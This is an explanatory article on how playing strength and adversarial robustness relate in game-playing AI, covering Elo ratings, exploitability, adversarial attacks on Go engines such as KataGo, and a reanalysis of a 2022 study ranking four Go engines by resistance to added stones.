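# Adversarial robustness and playing strength in game-playing AI

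## What playing strength and robustness measure

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker. People judge engines mostly by playing strength, which is how well an engine scores against ordinary opponents such as other engines, earlier versions of itself and human players. Robustness is how well the engine holds up when somebody picks the opponent or the position to make it fail. The best chess and Go engines have outplayed every human for years, but that strength does not guarantee robustness. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, plays far above the level of human professionals, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) described opponents trained to beat it that lose to amateurs. A year later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reported new attacks that still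 worked on retrained versions.

### The Elo rating

Engine testers usually express strength as an Elo rating, a single number per player, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The system turns the difference between two ratings into a predicted score. If player A has rating a and player B has rating b, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take an engine rated 3,200 against one rated 3,000. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 comes to 0.76. Over a hundred games the higher-rated engine should collect about 76 points. A player at 1,400 should do exactly as well against a player at 1,200, because only the difference enters the formula. The scale therefore has no natural zero. In a few small games researchers can supply one: *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used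 small boards of the connection game Hex, on which an existing program plays perfectly, and set perfect play at zero. Nobody can do that for full-size chess or Go.

After each game, the rating system adjusts a player's rating by the actual score minus the expected score, times a constant such as 16 or 32. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) showed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that when all players meet equally often, ratings stop changing once every player's predicted total score matches its actual total. Because the ratings depend only on these totals, very different patterns of wins and losses can produce the same ratings.

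An engine can have a serious weakness that barely affects its rating. Suppose it scores 76% against each of a hundred equally rated opponents, which puts it 200 points above them. If one opponent then discovers a trick that wins every game, the engine's overall score falls to about 75.2% and its rating drops by roughly 7 points. If that opponent never joins the pool, the rating does not change.

Ratings can also mislead when the pool contains many similar agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. With ten near-copies of B in the pool, the fitted ratings predict that A will beat C in only 63% of games, because the many close games outweigh the one-sided results between A and C. A rating is an average over whichever opponents happened to play, and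 a single number cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Similarly, an engine tuned against a fixed opponent may simply learn that opponent's flaws. To avoid this, the method in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) makes the best program the new opponent whenever progress levels off.

### Exploitability and best response

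Game theory offers a measure that involves no pool. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The value of such a game is the average result when both sides play perfectly. Now hold one player's strategy fixed and search all possible opponents for the one that scores highest against it: that opponent is the best response. Exploitability, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it, is the shortfall that results:

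exploitability = value of the game − score against the best response

Where the two seats differ, as with White and Black in chess, they average the shortfall over both.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how far exploitability can depart from match results. Suppose a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the value of the game is 0. If one player always throws rock and another picks each throw at random with equal probability, the random player wins, ties and loses a third of the time each. Both average zero, so the match suggests they are equally good. But always throwing paper beats the rock player in every game, so the rock player's exploitability is 1, the maximum. No opponent can average better than zero against the random player, so its exploitability is 0. A player that throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each falls in between. The best response to it is also to always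 throw paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an exploitability of 0.25.

A best response is tailored to one opponent's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, "always paper" is the best response to "always rock" but loses every game to "always scissors". *StratFormer* (2026), a study of poker-playing agents, notes that a best response can be highly exploitable if the opponent plays differently than expected. So a player that reliably beats a strong engine may otherwise be weak.

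Exploitability is hard to use as an everyday measure of robustness, partly because computing an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, and Go has about 10^170 positions. In large games, researchers instead train an opponent, and the amount it wins is a lower bound on the true exploitability. In Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, the neural-network opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained found 86% of the exact figure for a victim that played randomly. Nobody knows the corresponding percentage for Go. A win by the trained opponent proves that the victim has a weakness, but the victim may still have one if the opponent loses. When their method failed to beat later versions of a chess engine, Timbers and colleagues suspected that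 their opponent had never won a game to learn from.

Exploitability is also a blunt measure. A chess engine that plays superbly but loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that resigns on move one, because both lose every game to their best response. Yet the first is more robust in any sensible sense, because the clever line is hard to find. Researchers studying Go therefore usually ask how hard it is to make an engine lose. Tseng and colleagues use three criteria: the engine should not commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid; an attacker should need a great deal of computation to train a winning opponent; and the engine should be able to overcome its weaknesses when given more time per move. An engine could meet one criterion and fail another, so it is not always possible to say which of two engines is more robust.

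### Searching for positions and training adversaries

Researchers look for failures in two main ways. The first is to search for adversarial positions, in which an engine makes a gross error although it handles a similar position without trouble. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from a position in a recorded Go game and adds one or two stones that don't affect who is winning. An engine that searches more deeply confirms that the chances have barely changed. The search succeeds if the engine under test, called the victim, then plays a move that throws away a large part of its winning chances. The method chooses the added stones so that amateurs can check both that the stones are meaningless and that the victim's move is bad.

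The second way is to train an adversary, an agent built only to beat one particular engine. Wang and colleagues let theirs place stones or pass like any other player, from an ordinary opening, though during training and play it could query the victim's neural network to predict replies. Such an adversary has to reach positions that the victim plays badly, even though the victim chooses half of the moves. To rule out an adversary that wins by being the better player, they looked for one that loses to opponents whom the victim beats.

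One objection to the added-stones method is that its positions are unrealistic. The move record fed to the network implies that the engine has just played a pointless move, and an attacker who could force moves on an opponent would have easier ways to win. The objection is fair if the question is whether anyone can beat the engine in a game, but it is weaker for people who use an engine to analyse other people's games, where odd stones are common. Adding stones and playing against the engine test different things. One engine may misjudge many positions that its own play never allows, while another may have a single blind spot that an opponent can easily reach from the opening.

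### How the engines choose moves

Most of the engines in this literature follow AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Their core is a neural network that takes in a position and has two output branches, called the policy network and the value network. The policy network assigns each legal move a probability of being the right one, and the value network estimates the chance of winning. Li and colleagues describe such programs as combining a general search procedure, identical in every game, with knowledge about the particular game. The two networks supply that knowledge.

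The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is the average value found so far beyond that move. The other is a bonus, proportional to the policy network's probability for the move, which shrinks as the move collects visits.
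2. On reaching a position not yet in the tree, it adds the position and asks the value network for an estimate.
3. It folds that estimate into the averages of all the moves on the path, and starts again from the top.

Each round of search counts as one visit, also called a simulation or node in some papers. When the budget runs out, the engine normally plays the move with the most visits. With one visit, it plays the network's top-ranked move, while with thousands it examines many replies and counter-replies before choosing.

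The bonus makes search efficient, but it can also cause the search to neglect a good move that the policy network rates as unlikely. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the bonus is a constant times the move's probability, times the square root of the visits made so far, divided by one plus the visits to that move. Suppose the constant is 1 and the search has made 49 visits. A move with policy probability 60% and 40 visits has a bonus of 0.6 × 7/41, or about 0.10. A move with probability 1% and no visits has a bonus of 0.01 × 7, or 0.07. Unless the first move's average value has fallen, the search keeps passing over the second, even if that move would win the game immediately. The search will eventually try it, but the number of visits this takes depends on how badly the policy network has misjudged the position.

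Engines of this type learn by self-play, in which the engine plays games against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusts the policy network to imitate the search's choices and the value network to predict who won. The improved networks then guide the next batch. Training requires no human games and uses only the positions that the engine's own style of play produces.

Stockfish, the leading chess engine, uses a search descended from the classical alpha-beta method, which assumes that each side will pick its best move and abandons a branch as soon as one refutation shows it to be worse than an alternative already found. The engine searches to a shallow depth, then deeper, until time is up, using hand-tuned rules rather than a policy network to decide which moves to search less. A small neural network scores the positions at the ends of the lines, fast enough for Stockfish to examine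 millions of positions a second, many more than an AlphaZero-style engine with its larger network. Stockfish passes the result of best play up the tree, so one refutation found deep in a line changes that line's score at once. An AlphaZero-style search averages scores, so a refutation lowers the average only gradually, as visits shift towards it. Because of these differences, position counts for the two kinds of engine are not comparable.

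### Capture, groups and passing in Go

Much of the evidence comes from Go, and a few rules are enough to follow it. Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly beside the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board, even if it contains sixty stones. A group is normally safe once it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group can also form a ring around enemy stones, and like any other group, the ring is captured if it loses its last liberty. Players may not make a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

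In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts the points its stones occupy plus the empty areas that only its own stones border. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning they can't be saved from capture, and remove them. The Tromp–Taylor rules, common in computer Go, don't include this step in their unmodified form, so a dead stone left on the board can stop the opponent from counting the empty area around it. An engine that passes before capturing such stones can lose a game that human players would have scored as a win for it.

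### Comparing the two orders

To find out whether strength and robustness put engines in the same order, one needs a measure of rank agreement. Kendall's tau takes every pair of engines and checks whether both lists put the same one ahead:

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

Suppose three engines rank A, B, C by strength and B, A, C by robustness. Of the three pairs, the rankings agree on two (A above C and B above C) and disagree on one (A and B), so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. It ignores the size of the gaps between engines, and it means little when there are few engines. Three engines have only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings match perfectly one time in six. With four engines, they match one time in 24.

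An engine that played perfectly in every position would be fully robust, because it would lose nothing to any adversary and make no error in any position a researcher could construct. It would also be fully strong in the sense that no opponent could expect to come out ahead against it. It might still not top a table of results against weak players, because perfect play does not always punish mistakes as heavily as possible. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a Leduc hold'em agent to infer an opponent's habits from earlier hands. The agent won about 1.0 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the standard unit of betting) from a set of flawed players, while a baseline trained only against versions of itself won about 0.5.

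When players are imperfect, the same players can show any relationship between playing strength and robustness, depending on their opponents. The three rock-paper-scissors players above have fixed exploitabilities, and the table adds their average scores against two different pools of four opponents.

| Player | Exploitability | Pool of three "always scissors", one "always paper" | Pool of three "always paper", one "always scissors" |
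|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Half rock, quarter paper, quarter scissors | 0.25 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first pool, the most exploitable player is the strongest and tau is −1. In the second, the strength order is reversed, including the order of the two imperfect players, and tau is +1. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because no throw is inherently better than another. Chess and Go reward skills that help against nearly every opponent, so the strength and robustness rankings should agree more often in those games, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

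Poor results against ordinary opponents limit how robust an engine can be, because a best response by definition lowers an engine's average score at least as much as any opponent it has already met. If the value of a game is 0.5 and an engine averages 0.3 against its usual opponents, its exploitability is at least 0.2. Good results don't guarantee any level of robustness, since an engine that wins 99 games in 100 against ordinary opponents may still lose every game to an opponent it has never played.

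## Four views of how robustness and strength are related

Researchers and players disagree about how often strong engines have such weaknesses in practice, which can't be determined from the definitions. Some expect the weaknesses to disappear as engines improve, while others think robustness is a separate property that needs its own work. Some would not call an engine strong while a weak opponent can beat it, and some think many of the reported failures have little to do with skill. Several of the people below hold more than one of these views.

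### Robustness comes with strength

The simplest argument is that perfect play leaves an adversary nothing to exploit, so an engine should become harder to exploit as it gets stronger and makes fewer and smaller mistakes. Self-play should also help, because the engine spends its whole training looking for ways to beat itself and should therefore find and repair any weakness that is easy to discover. Wang and colleagues, who reject the conclusion, explain that this hope has a basis in theory, since idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's summary for general readers, mentions people who assumed that such flaws would vanish once AI systems became capable enough.

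Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) give the most developed support for this view in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They picture every possible strategy for a game such as Go arranged by general strength, with the weakest at the bottom. The width at each height is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles, as rock, paper and scissors do. They argue that the resulting shape resembles a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because moderately skilled players have many styles, each good against some opponents and bad against others. Near the top, style matters less and the more skilled player usually wins. If the best engines are close to the top, a generally weak opponent should hardly ever have a way to beat them.

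Czarnecki and colleagues proved that long cycles exist. Their proof uses a numbered set of strategies and any table of which should beat which. Each strategy encodes its own number in its early moves, reads the opponent's number from the replies, and then plays to win or lose, whichever result the table specifies. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one enormous cycle. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits of information by filling its own half of the board in a chosen order, and either player can then resign to produce the required result. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, all of them weak because they spend the opening on signalling.

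Experiments with nine games support the narrow top, but there is no such proof for it. Czarnecki and colleagues generally sampled about 1,000 programs per game by varying how far standard search programs looked ahead and which random numbers they used, and they added some programs that try to lose. They matched every program against every other and sorted the programs into clusters. The first cluster holds the programs in an unexploitable mixture of the whole sample, the second holds those in an unexploitable mixture of the remaining programs, and so on. A big cluster means that many programs of similar strength beat each other in cycles. Clusters were biggest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends.

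The experiment is weak evidence about adversaries. Its Go games were played on a 3-by-3 board, and the sampling didn't look for opponents that beat one strong program but few others, so it could easily have missed them. Czarnecki and colleagues also mention that human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, and suggest that cycles may hinder learning algorithms more than people.

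Wang and colleagues offered KataGo as a counterexample in 2023. Their adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but most amateurs beat the adversary. In the simplest version of the spinning-top model, strategies are arranged in layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it. A cycle can exist only within one layer, so KataGo, the amateurs and the adversary would all have to be in the same layer.

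A defender of the model can answer that KataGo is not yet close enough to perfect play. In *go lives* (2026), Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse, who is confident that KataGo is within one stone of it, or about 14 points. But his estimate assumes a perfect player who doesn't know which mistakes KataGo will make, and an adversary's whole advantage is that it has learned them.

In an earlier experiment, *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned competitive games through self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The adversarial blocker trained for less than 3% as long as the runner. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. It won 86% of games, against 47% for a normal blocker. Blockers that moved at random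 or not at all won less than 1%, so strange behavior alone can't explain the result. Tseng and colleagues raise a similar doubt here, pointing out that these robots performed below human level and so may have been vulnerable only because they weren't very good. That question led Wang and colleagues to attack a superhuman engine.

### Strength and robustness are separate properties

One result from the robot experiment is harder to explain by the players being weak. Gleave and colleagues made a blindfolded copy of the runner that was given a fixed, typical position for the blocker instead of its real one. The normal blocker won 78% of games against the blindfolded runner, compared with 47% against the sighted one. Against the adversary, the blindfolded runner won 99% of games, while the sighted one lost 86%. Seeing the opponent therefore made the runner stronger in ordinary games but more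 vulnerable to this adversary. The blindfolded runner might not have been the more robust of the two if a new adversary had been trained against it.

One argument that robustness and strength are separate in Go is that an engine learns from the positions that arise in self-play, so a mistake that almost never comes up has almost no effect on its training. David Wu, KataGo's creator, applied this argument to the ring-shaped groups behind the cyclic attack in a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. A method of judging groups that fails on these rings therefore works more than 99.9% of the time, and training does little to replace it with a correct but more complicated one. More self-play of the same kind would improve the rest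 of the engine's play but could leave this error uncorrected.

Tseng and colleagues give three reasons why robustness should also be easy to achieve in Go, which makes failure there more telling. The engines' ordinary play is far above human level, whereas image classifiers and language models struggle to surpass people. An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn. And Go is inherently adversarial, so playing well does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attack, whereas the two can conflict in image recognition. Even so, none of the defences they tested in 2024 withstood newly trained adversaries. They concluded that nobody should expect better average play and simple defences together to produce robustness.

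Neither team claims that strength is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo was harder to beat when it searched more, and they call search a valid tool for improving robustness. They also say that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable. They claim that better average performance doesn't guarantee better worst-case performance, so researchers have to test and improve the worst case directly.

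### Worst-case play is part of strength

Poker researchers often judge a program by how much it could lose to its best response as well as by its match results. Wang and colleagues cite work that used search to put a lower bound on this loss in some poker variants. By this standard, a program that wins most of its matches but could lose heavily to its best response is not yet a very good player.

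Lantz objects that the aim in poker is to win a lot of money, and unexploitable play fails to win much of the money available. In Lantz's view, someone who plays an unexploitable strategy against a drunk tourist is playing badly. This is a good reason not to make exploitability the only measure of skill, but it can still count as one part.

The LessWrong post applied similar reasoning to Go. Its author had at first assumed that anything able to beat KataGo must be a strong player. Then it emerged that novices could beat the adversary, and that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on Wang's team, could beat KataGo with the adversary's method. The author concluded that superhuman Go engines probably did not exist. The post was originally titled *Go has been un-solved*, but the author renamed it after readers pointed out that a game is "solved" only when the result of perfect play is known, which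 was never true of Go.

One reader who found the original title misleading argued that people were merely carrying out a strategy that a computer had found, using perhaps 7–14% as much computation as went into training KataGo. The author saw no difference from ordinary preparation. A chess player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a refutation of one of his openings and wins with it has still beaten Carlsen. People win games by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever that knowledge came from.

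The critic answered that a player who had queried a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case. The author replied that nobody can memorise every winning line, so the player would have to learn a general idea and apply it at the board, which is what playing chess is. But the author also doubted that Carlsen had any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit. If so, KataGo has a kind of weakness that top human players don't, whoever is right about preparation.

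The same critic had also objected that the flaw might be specific to KataGo. A member of Wang's team replied that the same adversary, with no further training, had won 3.5% of its games against another superhuman engine, ELF OpenGo. By the Elo formula, a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating in the world's top 250. Yet the adversary loses to the team member who replied, a self-described weak amateur. The critic then withdrew the objection.

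In the dispute over the word "superhuman", some researchers have since begun to qualify it. In July 2024, in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave said that his team had begun to write "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Both phrasings report worst-case performance separately instead of requiring it to be superhuman too.

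Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, accepts the description for ordinary play. In July 2026 he played KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (Son, 2026) reported that he chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin lost the first game and won the next two, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

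Morse told Lantz that the ring trick played no part in Shin's wins and would no longer work, because KataGo has trained on the positions it used to misjudge. But in 2024 Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo versions with such training still lost to new variants of the trick. Shin had spent months studying KataGo, and in the second game he got through a notoriously complicated opening sequence by playing answers he had memorised from it. Most people would call that good preparation, but it is hard to say exactly how it differs from learning the ring trick.

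### Many failures say little about skill

Lan and colleagues object that the first attack on KataGo, which tricks the engine into passing too early, wins only under unmodified Tromp–Taylor scoring, and that by any realistic judgement KataGo has won. Some Go players dismissed the first draft of Wang's work on similar grounds, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the community site MetaFilter. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under those rules and was set to use them. Passing early was therefore a mistake in the game it was playing, although it reveals little about KataGo's understanding of Go as people play it. The later cyclic attack avoids the objection because it wins by capturing a large group.

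Wang and colleagues object that positions with added stones are unrealistic, so each team discounts the kind of failure that the other studies. One kind depends on a scoring rule that human players seldom use, and the other on positions that the engine would not reach on its own.

Morse's objection is broader, because he thinks KataGo misplays many other kinds of position, most of them too complicated for people to exploit. He also thinks developers can fix each weakness through training once somebody finds it. Every player makes mistakes, Shin included, and Morse considers hunting for them "not really about Go". Wu's estimate offers some support, since a weakness that shows up in fewer than one game in a thousand hardly matters to people who use KataGo for practice or analysis. It matters much more against opponents who know about it, because they can try to build a ring in every game.

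### Where the views part

The most direct way to test whether robustness comes with strength is to rank engines on both and compare the rankings. If it does, the rankings should nearly match, with Kendall's tau close to 1. If the two are separate, some stronger engines should be easier to defeat with adversarial attacks than weaker ones.

An engine can gain strength by searching more or by training longer, and one of these may reduce its vulnerability more than the other. People who consider robustness and strength separate can accept that both methods reduce vulnerability, as long as an attacker can still train a winning adversary with reasonable effort. For the optimists to be right, the effort required must rise until attacks become impractical.

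How many of the failures Morse and Lan and colleagues can fairly set aside depends on whether an opponent can cause them in a real game under rules that people use.

If exploiters played in the rating pool often enough, a vulnerable engine's rating would fall, and a single rating might then measure both strength and robustness. The adversary's results are evidence against this view. Its score against ELF OpenGo implies a rating among the world's best players, but its losses to amateurs imply a very low one, and no single rating predicts both.

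## Ranking four Go engines by strength and by resistance to added stones

In 2022 Lan and colleagues ranked four Go engines by robustness to added stones and compared that ranking with the engines' playing strength. They attacked each engine's policy and value networks separately. By their measure, the robustness ranking of the policy networks matched the order of playing strength, but that of the value networks did not.

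The four engines were KataGo; Leela Zero, a crowd-sourced project; ELF OpenGo, from Facebook; and CGI, from a university group in Taiwan. Lan and colleagues ranked KataGo far above Leela Zero, Leela Zero above ELF, and ELF level with CGI. KataGo won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both used 800 visits a move, a gap of at least about 800 Elo points. In David Wu's paper introducing KataGo, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the last Leela Zero networks tested were also well above ELF at equal visits.

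### What counts as a successful attack

One example starts from a game that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Black can capture a valuable white group by playing on the bottom edge. Lan and colleagues added two stones that make no difference, one at the top of the board and one at the bottom. KataGo, with 50 visits, then let the white group live by playing elsewhere to save four black stones, which an amateur can see is the wrong choice.

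A program that searches for such failures needs an automatic way to tell that the added stones are pointless and that the move is bad. Lan and colleagues gave this job to an examiner, which was KataGo itself with a large 40-block network and 800 visits. Call the original position s and the position with added stones s′. The examiner's estimate of the chance that the player to move will win is V, and the victim's estimate is v, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A value attack succeeds if a pair of positions meets four conditions:

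1. The same player is to move in both positions, and V(s) and V(s′) differ by at most 0.1.
2. Each added stone, taken alone, does no more for its owner than a pass would, again to within 0.1. It also lies in an area that KataGo's network confidently assigns to one side.
3. The victim judges the original position correctly, with v(s) within 0.15 of V(s).
4. The victim misjudges the new position, with v(s′) at least 0.5 away from V(s′). A stricter version of the attack requires a gap of 0.7.

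In a policy attack, conditions 3 and 4 apply to the victim's preferred move instead of its estimate. The move it prefers in s must be sound, and the move it prefers in s′ must lower its winning chances by at least 0.5 (or 0.7), according to the examiner. Two more conditions make the error easier for a person to check. The first move must still be good with the added stones, and the second must also be a blunder without them.

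A policy attack can do more harm than a value attack. If it succeeds, the engine plays a losing move, at least when it plays without searching. A value attack can succeed without harming the engine's play, because the engine can still find the right move when its value network is wrong about who is winning.

The attack adds either one stone, with the other side passing, or two stones, one of each colour. Lan and colleagues tried two stones only where one had failed, so the two-stone success rates below include games in which one stone was enough.

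The added stones can mislead the examiner as well as the victim. To guard against this, Lan and colleagues took the examiner's top move in s, played it in s′, and had the examiner evaluate the resulting position. They then used whichever estimate was better for the player to move.

### Filtering the candidates

An average game offered about 600,000 candidate positions. Checking them all with the examiner would take far too long, because it runs 800 visits on each position while the victim's bare network needs a single evaluation. Lan and colleagues avoided most of this work with a simple bound. If the stones are harmless, V(s′) lies within 0.1 of V(s). So if v(s′) is at least 0.5 away from V(s′), it must be at least 0.4 away from V(s), a number the examiner has already computed:

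|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

Suppose the examiner estimates Black's chance of winning at 80% in the original position. After harmless stones are added, its estimate has to stay between 70% and 90%. If the victim's estimate falls to 45%, the gap between the two estimates can't exceed 45 percentage points, so the search drops the candidate without running the examiner. If the victim's estimate falls to 35%, the gap could be as large as 55 points, so the search has to run the examiner. This filter removed more than 99% of candidates.

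The search also works backwards from the end of the game. A stone that gains something late in the game would usually have gained something one move earlier, so the program rarely has to recheck it. The two shortcuts together usually made the search more than 100 times faster than brute force.

Lan and colleagues then showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan (roughly from a good club player to a strong one). The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and they agreed on the other 10% after longer thought and discussion. With the original best move as a hint, they recognised as losing moves all the blunders by networks playing without search and 70% of those by engines that had searched, because search tends to remove the crudest errors.

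### The results for the four engines

Lan and colleagues ran the attacks on 99 games from five sources: AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, its games against an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, Master's games against human champions, and the finals of two professional tournaments. Because attacks on full engines are slow, they compared the four engines' networks without search. The percentages in the table are the share of games in which the attack succeeded. "Positions searched" is the average number of positions the attacked network evaluated per attack, so a higher number means a more robust network.

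| Attack and threshold | Measure | KataGo | Leela Zero | ELF | CGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, 0.5 | One stone | 99% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| | Two stones | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| | Positions searched | 6,152 | 37,533 | 11,108 | 40 |
| Value, 0.7 | One stone | 86% | 70% | 65% | 100% |
| | Two stones | 94% | 84% | 87% | 100% |
| | Positions searched | 44,638 | 96,134 | 42,503 | 45 |
| Policy, 0.5 | One stone | 70% | 92% | 93% | 87% |
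| | Two stones | 92% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| | Positions searched | 128,228 | 17,218 | 16,387 | 16,495 |
| Policy, 0.7 | One stone | 55% | 75% | 77% | 75% |
| | Two stones | 82% | 93% | 88% | 89% |
| | Positions searched | 231,895 | 36,438 | 31,258 | 24,915 |

None of the networks is robust in absolute terms. Lan and colleagues raised the threshold for a successful attack on KataGo to 0.9, so that a near-certain win had to turn into a near-certain loss. Even then, two added stones were enough for the value attack to succeed in 62% of games and the policy attack in 48%.

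Lan and colleagues rank the engines from most to least robust against the value attack as Leela Zero, ELF, KataGo and CGI. When the attack succeeded equally often against several engines, they used the number of positions searched to separate them. This happened at the 0.5 threshold, where adding two stones was enough for the attack to succeed in every game against three of the four networks. Against the policy attack, they rank KataGo far ahead, then Leela Zero, then ELF and CGI about equal, which is also the engines' order of playing strength.

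### How well the orders agree

Because ELF and CGI are tied in strength, Kendall's tau needs a small correction. The version called tau-b leaves tied pairs out of the comparison:

tau-b = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / √(pairs untied in one list × pairs untied in the other)

The four engines form six pairs. Five pairs differ in strength, and the sixth, ELF and CGI, is tied. In the value order, three of the five agree with the strength order: KataGo above CGI, Leela Zero above ELF, and Leela Zero above CGI. The other two disagree because KataGo ranks below both Leela Zero and ELF. Tau-b is therefore (3 − 2)/√(5 × 6), or about 0.18. In the stated policy order, all five pairs agree and ELF and CGI are again tied, so tau-b is 5/√(5 × 5) = 1.

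Whether the strength and robustness rankings match perfectly depends on how one reads the results. With two added stones and a threshold of 0.7, Leela Zero, the second-strongest engine, is the least robust. The policy attack succeeded against it in 93% of games, more often than against ELF or CGI. Tau-b falls to 0.18, the same as for the value order. The table below gives tau-b for each of the twelve ways of ranking the engines.

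| Attack and threshold | One-stone success | Two-stone success | Positions searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Value, 0.7 | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Policy, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Policy, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The number of positions searched supports Lan and colleagues' policy order at both thresholds. Its tau-b of 0.91 is the highest possible for a measure that separates ELF from CGI. It is reasonable to prefer this measure, since success rates near 100% leave little room to tell engines apart. But it is an average that a few long searches can dominate, and it depends on the order of the search. The search starts at the end of the game, and CGI's value network failed after about 40 positions. The network must therefore go wrong in nearly finished positions, and the count is little evidence of how it would do in the middle of a game.

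Many of the differences are also too small to trust. Leela Zero's 93% and ELF's 88% differ by about five games out of 99, little more than one standard error if the games are independent. KataGo's results stand out more clearly. With one stone and a threshold of 0.7, the policy attack succeeded against KataGo in 55% of games, compared with at least 75% for the others. The value attack succeeded against KataGo in 86% of games, compared with 70% for Leela Zero and 65% for ELF. Each gap is roughly three standard errors. So KataGo, the strongest engine, had the policy network that was hardest to mislead, but its value network was easier to mislead than those of two much weaker engines. KataGo's results are better evidence than any of the tau values because they don't depend on how the weaker engines rank among themselves.

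It isn't clear why the two networks differ in this way. One possible reason is that a position can have an obvious best move even when it's hard to tell who is ahead. A policy network only has to rank that move above the others, but a value network has to predict the result. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) found a similar difference in much smaller games, where AlphaZero's policy can be right even when its value estimate for the same position is badly wrong.

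### Reasons to doubt the policy ranking

Four engines are a very small sample. Because ELF and CGI can go in either order, two of the 24 possible orders fit the strength order, so an unrelated ranking would match it perfectly one time in 12. With several measures to choose from, the chance that at least one matches is higher. A tau-b of 0.18 is almost no evidence of a relationship, because a random order without ties does at least that well half the time.

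The tie between ELF and CGI is uncertain. Lan and colleagues take CGI from *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (Wu, Wei and Wu, 2020), which describes two versions of the engine. The ordinary version won 47% of its games against ELF. For the second version, Wu and colleagues trained 16 copies together, repeatedly replacing the weakest with modified copies of the strongest. This version won 74% of its games against ELF, which puts it about 180 Elo points higher. If CGI counts as stronger than ELF, tau-b falls from 0.18 to 0 for the value order and from 1 to 0.91 for the stated policy order.

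KataGo was both victim and examiner, which may have distorted its results in either direction. Stones that mislead KataGo's network may also mislead the examiner, because a KataGo network guides the examiner's search. The examiner could then miss a real blunder, making KataGo look more robust than it is. The hint reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

The selection of positions may have worked against KataGo. Lan and colleagues left out positions that the KataGo-based examiner's network judged differently with and without search, so the network already judged the remaining ones well. The other engines' networks would disagree with the examiner about some of these, and the value attack skips any position that the victim initially misjudges. KataGo may therefore have had more positions open to attack. An examiner unrelated to all four engines would avoid this problem, but no unrelated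 public engine of comparable strength was available in 2022.

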